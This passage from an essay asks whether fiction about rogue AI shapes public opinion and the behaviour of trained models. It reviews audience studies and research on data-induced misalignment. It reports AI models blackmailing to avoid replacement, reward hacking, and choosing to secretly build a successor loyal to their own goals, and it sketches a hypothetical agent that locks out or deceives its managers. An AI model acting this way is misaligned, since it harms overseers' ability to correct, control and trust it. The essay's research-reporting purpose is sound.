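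*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), an experiment with 1,936 Americans, comes closer to testing the Terminator's influence. Some participants saw pictures of the Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, a murderous AI from the Avengers films. Others saw virtual assistants, friendly robots or no pictures. Participants also read a sentence about AI's benefits, one about its dangers, both or neither, and then rated their support for AI from 0 to 4.

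The frightening pictures had no clear effect by themselves. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw them with a warning that AI could "spell the end of humanity", and highest (2.70) among those who saw Siri and Alexa with the sentence about benefits. So the image that annoys Javorsky so much may have little effect without an added argument. But the experiment used pictures rather than stories, and every frightening machine in it was a typical film villain.

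No experiment has turned up that compares stories about a malicious AI with stories about an indifferent one, although much of the advice depends on how they compare. A simple experiment could use two versions of the story about the shipping agent that locks its managers out of the depot. In one version the agent would hate the staff, and in the other it would have learned to want empty vans. Readers would then say how worried they were and answer factual questions about AI, because a version could do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the effect were as small as the difference between Bingaman's two sentences, each version would need about 540 readers for an 80% chance of detecting it.

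Non-fiction can also change opinions quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the risk that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe loss of human power rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20% lowered them. The attendees had chosen to come and were already unusually worried, so a cinema audience might react very differently.

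### From worried viewers to new laws

In *When can Fiction Change the World?*, Timothy Underwood, the Jane Austen novelist who decided to write about AI, describes four ways fiction can change opinions. A novel can make sympathisers more passionate, as *Uncle Tom's Cabin* did with Northerners who already disliked slavery. It can also make readers care about people they had ignored, show them a new point of view, or bring its fans together in a community. Policy may stay the same even if a story changes minds, but the new opinions can affect it through one powerful person, such as Reagan, or through a mass movement.

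None of these depends much on accuracy, but the audience's resistance does. Underwood thinks that people who reject a book's picture of the world seldom read it, and that those who do look for an excuse to disbelieve it. Slave owners called *Uncle Tom's Cabin* unrealistic, and a sceptical engineer who finds a mistake about language models on page 10 has an equally good excuse to stop reading.

Personal experience also makes people harder to persuade. In research that Underwood cites, people asked to think of a murder trial remembered one from the screen, but people asked to think of a road accident remembered a real one. He noted that AI researchers spent every day with machines that were "extremely dumb" and didn't destroy the world. Since then, the machines have become far more capable, and ordinary viewers use them too, so viewers can now compare a fictional AI with a real one. Accuracy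 about how an AI talks and works is therefore probably more persuasive than it used to be.

Underwood also warns that the effects may not last. Psychology students who read *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, a non-fiction book about food, moved towards its views, but a year later most of the change had disappeared.

*Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster* offers a possible answer to this, which is to make the film so realistic that the news keeps reminding people of it. It suggests opening in mid-2025 with flawed chatbots and stupid agents, while everyone is busy with wars and celebrity gossip. AI would then improve very slowly on screen, and the world would end only in the last few minutes. A commenter added that if the early events later happened in real life, people would think back to the film. The news in July 2026 would have given such a film free publicity if its second act had shown an AI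 escaping from a test.

The proposal's other reason for the slow build-up is that people find exponential growth hard to imagine. If the AI's abilities doubled every ten minutes of a two-hour film, they would have reached only 1/64 of their final level after an hour, and half of it ten minutes before the end. Viewers who had felt safe for most of the film would understand their mistake better than if they had seen a graph.

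However, an ending in which everyone dies may make the audience feel that nothing can be done. Howell (2011) stresses in *Lights, camera... action?*, a study of a climate film, that people need to believe they can do something about a problem and that it is worth doing. Underwood warns that climate novels can leave readers too depressed to act. *The Day After Tomorrow* mostly avoided this, since only about 10% of the German viewers thought its message was that nothing could be done. But in that film the hero saves his son, and many other people survive.

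Another commenter on the proposal suggested a better ending. Each time humanity dies, a narrator would rewind time and the main character would try something different, such as joining an alignment team, protesting or calling a politician. Most attempts would fail, but the film would finish with governments negotiating an agreement and the outcome still in doubt. This gives viewers several things to try without promising that any of them will work.

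### Can a story teach without lecturing?

One objection to all these plans is that stories written to teach are usually bad. A commenter on Harms's essay agreed that fiction is powerful, but he called Soviet and Chinese propaganda films terrible or at best cheesy, and contrasted them with American films that conveyed a way of life without announcing it. He added that a bad essay is usually still readable, whereas bad fiction is "excruciating". Underwood agrees that readers discount a message when they can tell a book is promoting a political view, and that teenagers mock television shows that warn them about drugs.

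If they are right, an author can lose readers by trying too hard to prove that a story is accurate. A correct lecture on instrumental convergence might persuade fewer people than a silly chase scene. One LessWrong commenter complained similarly about the narration in *That Alien Message*, a film he thought brilliant. He said the narrator interprets everything, so viewers can't form their own opinions, and anyone who disagrees may find the narration condescending.

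A reader of Underwood's essay suggested that people hearing a political argument get stuck on the facts and never consider how they feel. When a novel works, they accept the author's facts for a while, discover how they feel about them, and only then ask whether the real world is like that. On this account, the story has to be gripping first, but accuracy matters once readers start to ask that question. The Norwich viewer had reached that point when they couldn't believe in the film's overnight ice age.

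Bard, Olsberg and Harms have all looked for ways to teach without preaching, but writers can't fully control the lesson people take from a story. Underwood describes a climate novel that ends with one main character betraying and murdering another. Conservative and moderate readers concluded that you can't trust anyone.

A smaller lesson may be easier to get across. Underwood recalls that a Harvard professor persuaded many television shows to include a designated driver, someone who stays sober to drive the others home, in episodes where characters went out drinking. The characters didn't have to give speeches about road deaths. An office comedy could similarly show somebody checking that a new AI agent's off switch works before letting it run the payroll.

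## Could stories about rogue AI teach real systems to misbehave?

Developers train language models on huge collections of text, including novels, film summaries and forum posts about machines that turn against people. Some researchers worry that models learn from these stories how an AI is supposed to behave. If they do, a writer who makes a dangerous fictional AI more believable could make real systems slightly more dangerous, and the advice on plausible plots would work against its purpose.

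### From the page to the model

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. To predict a thriller well, it has to learn how characters in thrillers act, including the computers. In the second stage, post-training, the developer trains it to behave as a helpful assistant. But no developer can cover every situation, and in an unfamiliar one the model may revert to acting like whichever character fits the text so far.

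Suppose an AI agent that handles a company's email finds a message saying that a new system will replace it on Friday. Nothing like this came up in post-training, but AIs in fiction seldom accept being replaced. The agent might threaten somebody simply because that is what usually happens next in a story. Transformer describes this as role-play and notes that a misaligned character could lie dormant in a model until the right prompt triggers it.

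An agent that reads office email has much more in common with the AI in a careful novel set in 2026 than with Skynet, because the novel's AI works for an ordinary firm and has an understandable reason to avoid being shut down. If models imitate the character that fits them best, the careful novel is more harmful than a Skynet story. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, from the AI Futures Project, partly concedes this in a footnote about the group's own scenario, *AI 2027*. The group writes that if the scenario proved eerily accurate, an AI might identify with the one in it instead of R2-D2 or the Terminator, but they don't expect to be that accurate. Nobody seems to have compared how plausible and silly AI stories affect a model, so this part of the worry is still a guess.

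Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made the general argument in March 2025 in *Self-Fulfilling Misalignment Data Might Be Poisoning Our AI Models*. His main example was a blog post about how powerful models will probably have bad goals, so he was worried about AI safety writing at least as much as about novels. He had noticed that the misconduct researchers found in models looked suspiciously like what people had already predicted online. The predictions may have helped to cause the behaviour, though it is also possible that the predictions were right or that researchers find only what they look for.

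Models can pick up habits from descriptions. In one experiment that Transformer recounts, researchers trained a model on text that included the statements "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. Anthropic reported that Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI during training, probably because it had learned from transcripts that Anthropic had published with its research. Even so, Turner called the whole idea "pretty hypothetical". Shallow Review's *Hyperstition studies* estimates that between one and ten full-time researchers are studying it.

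### Documents about cheating

Turner could already cite one experiment at Anthropic. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive phone review might leave out the faults that customers have reported.

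The researchers had Claude write two sets of documents. One described an imaginary world in which Claude cheats like this all the time, and the other a world in which it never does. Neither set included an example of the cheating itself. In the largest model they tested, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first set and fell to 3.5% after training on the second.

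Realistic post-training then removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviour, such as deception, though some weaker effects remained. The experiment also used about a thousand novels' worth of documents about a cheating Claude, all on one subject and about one named model.

A week later, the Effective Altruism Forum post *Consider keeping your threat models private* warned writers that publishing descriptions of how AI could go wrong might make autonomous AI more likely to go wrong in those ways. A novelist who took this seriously would have to give up misalignment plots, or at least the plausible ones.

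### Four models raised on different text

Hu and colleagues trained models on their documents after pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead compared small language models pretrained on different material about AI.

One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed documents that discussed AI or mentioned evil machines such as HAL, about 9% of the total. Two more models learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of their training. An AI in a difficult situation does the wrong thing in one set of these documents and the right thing in the other. The documents were written as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, passages of science fiction and film summaries.

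The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations, each with two possible actions. In one, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model chooses between building its successor to follow the developers' goals and secretly building it to follow the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Situations covered by the invented documents | Other situations |
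|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The model that had read little about AI made better choices than the one trained on ordinary text, which supports Turner's suspicion. Extra documents about bad AIs made surprisingly little difference. The model trained on them made the bad choice 51% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. But when the researchers added such documents only in the last 1% of training, the rate rose to 73.5%. Documents about good AIs had a large effect whenever they were added.

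All the models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained on text about bad AIs throughout also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later. But the harm lasted in some models that were given the bad examples only late in training.

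These models were far too weak to act as agents, so the experiment measured their quiz answers rather than how they would behave in an office. The good examples also did not prevent the broad hostility that training on insecure code can produce.

A side experiment is more relevant to novelists. Tice and colleagues tried long fiction about kind AIs and found that it worked much less well than their short documents. They suspect that too much of a story is about scenery, plot and other characters. Unlike most of the stories, the short documents also resembled the test questions. The researchers didn't test this, but if stories about bad AIs are diluted in the same way, a 400-page thriller would influence a model less than the same amount of text listing what a scheming AI would do.

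### What OpenAI and Anthropic found

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the documents from this experiment on a much more capable model, similar to the company's reasoning model o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about good AIs, another on 230,000 about bad ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, leaving out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect.

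On the original quiz, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, both copies that had read the documents behaved at least as well as the one that hadn't. When the copies worked as agents, the three didn't differ significantly on average. The copy trained on good examples did better in a version of the blackmail test, but the copy trained on bad examples did better in a test of concern for human well-being. OpenAI has no good explanation for results like that. One possibility is that a model that has read about misalignment of any kind learns good behaviour more quickly afterwards.

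Anthropic puts much more of the blame on fiction. In May 2026, according to Euronews (2026), the company traced Claude's blackmail to "internet text that portrays AI as evil". Kutasov and colleagues think Claude took the blackmail test for the opening of a dramatic story, and that it most likely learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* collects similar remarks by the company's leaders. A hyperstition is an idea that comes true because people spread it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has written that AIs might be power-hungry because of a personality "emerging from fiction or pre-training".

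Kutasov and colleagues also tried to reduce misbehavior with stories. They generated stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. None of the stories was written to be about blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. The narrator explains what the AI is thinking as it does things like set a boundary or cope with criticism. Training on such stories together with documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In one comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misconduct to between a third and three quarters of the rate with the documents alone.

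This is good evidence that stories about kind AIs can improve a real one, but it doesn't prove that stories about cruel ones caused the blackmail. Claude might have learned to blackmail from thrillers about people, in which an employee about to be fired finds out about the boss's affair. To find out, Anthropic would have to train a model without any stories about evil AIs and see whether it still blackmailed Kyle.

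The two companies' results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions, because the experiments differed. OpenAI used somebody else's scenarios and did no safety training. Anthropic wrote its own material to describe one character, and found that the improvement lasted through later safety training.

### Five thousand novels about nice machines

Long before these results, the AI Futures Project doubted that pretraining has much influence on a finished model. It noted that Claude seems to care about animal rights more than most people on the internet do and doesn't behave like the Terminator. But it argued that if bad stories did make AIs behave badly, good stories should have the opposite effect, and developers would only need to supply "one million stories of AIs behaving well".

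The blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on that post, thought this was a joke. Then Aaron Silverbook asked Alexander's grants programme for money to do it. *Here's an Idea for You* (2025) reproduces Alexander's announcement of the resulting $5,000 grant for "approximately five thousand novels about AI going well".

In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Silverbook roughly guessed that a training set might have a trillion words, including 700 million words of fiction about misbehaving AIs and 300 million about good ones. An AI could write a 100,000-word book for a few dollars, so about $7,000 would double the supply of fiction about good AIs. On the same guesses, a novel of that length would be a ten-millionth of the training text, and all the fiction about bad AIs would be only 0.07%, whereas Tice and colleagues used a dose of about 1%.

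Silverbook delivered the novels. He explains in *Silicon Morality Plays* that they retell existing plots because AI models are bad at knowing when to end a story and produce a "flavorless sloploaf" without a plot to follow. One retells *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* with a supportive AI companion who doesn't turn evil in the third act. *Machining Friction* calls the texts formulaic, guesses that they are "mind-numbingly dull", and asks whether people want AI fiction to be interesting or healthy.

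These dull novels were also among the long stories that did poorly in the side experiment by Tice and colleagues. Silverbook's next set of stories avoided AI and instead described a kind of angel that loves humanity. The researchers planned to train a model on these stories and then tell it that it was one of the angels. *Special Persona Training* reports "mildly positive results", though Silverbook hadn't really expected the idea to work at all.

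A human author who wants to write a good AI could learn more from the short documents that did work. In many of them, the AI considers doing something wrong and decides against it. The shipping agent could discover that its managers plan to switch it off, draft a forged message to stop them, and then delete it and tell them what it had nearly done. The managers would still have to decide whether to trust it. This plot has more tension than one about a companion who is always pleasant.

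### Hope for human readers

The Future of Life Institute was asking for hopeful stories in 2022 for a different reason, which was to influence people. Its *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* argues that there are plenty of warnings about dystopia and too few plausible visions of a future worth steering towards. Javorsky similarly argues in Scientific American that you can't build a good future if you aren't imagining one.

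The institute's Worldbuilding Competition offered a total of $100,000 for detailed histories of a future in which people had solved the alignment problem by 2045. In one entry, a central AI distributes goods fairly, and in another, AI governance programs argue for peace. But hope could conflict with accuracy. One finalist published a separate appendix of doubts, including grim risks that had seemed irresponsible to discuss in the entry.

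For the Blue Sky contest, the institute and Hollywood, Health & Society asked screenwriters for television pilots set in a better future. The winning script is set in a town where AI serves everybody equally, and the first murder in a generation shakes the residents' faith in their near-utopia. The main difficulty with this kind of story is creating a plot while keeping the AI helpful, and the writer found a way to do both.

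Stories could also change a chatbot's behaviour by changing what its users expect. Scientific American describes an MIT Media Lab study in which people who expected a chatbot to be manipulative set off a hostile feedback loop, and it ended up acting as they had feared. A film could have this effect even if no developer trained a model on its script.

### Should writers censor themselves?

Even if rogue-AI stories do some harm, developers are in a much better position to prevent it than novelists. They choose the training data, so they can filter out stories about AI villains, or label them as bad examples and train the model not to draw on them. According to Transformer, filtering works only if it catches roughly 90% of the problem texts, whereas a model trained on labels can learn to recognise bad examples that nobody has labelled.

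Filtering has a drawback, too. A commenter on *Alignment Pretraining* objected that a filter would remove the text that gives a model most of its knowledge about whether an AI has acted well or badly. Without that text, the model would be less able to correct itself if it began behaving badly during later training. It would presumably also give poor advice to anyone who asked about the risks of AI or wanted help writing a thriller.

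Self-censorship would achieve very little by comparison. The AI Futures Project considers its own writing a negligible share of what AIs read, and thinks the benefit of getting people to consider the future outweighs any harm. It compares relying on self-censorship to locking yourself in a self-driving car whose destination depends on everything anyone has ever written, then begging people not to mention Death Valley. Its preferred remedy is a training method that reliably gives an AI the right values whatever it has read.

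A science fiction writer who commented on the article in Transformer rejects the worry more completely. The writer argues that AIs in fiction and in reality both behave badly because it makes sense from their point of view. A sufficiently intelligent machine would work out instrumental goals, such as staying switched on, without reading any novels. It would also understand bad behaviour once it had learned what good behaviour is.

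The Kyle experiments offer some support to both sides. GPT-4.1 used blackmail mainly to protect its goal, as the science fiction writer would predict, but Claude Opus 4 often did so without that reason, as if it were playing a part. The shipping agent's calculation doesn't depend on fiction, so deleting every story about a rogue AI wouldn't change it.

As an easy precaution, writers who are still uneasy can give their AI an invented name. An expert told the AI Futures Project that the danger is greater when a text describes a specific, named model, because a later model might identify with it.
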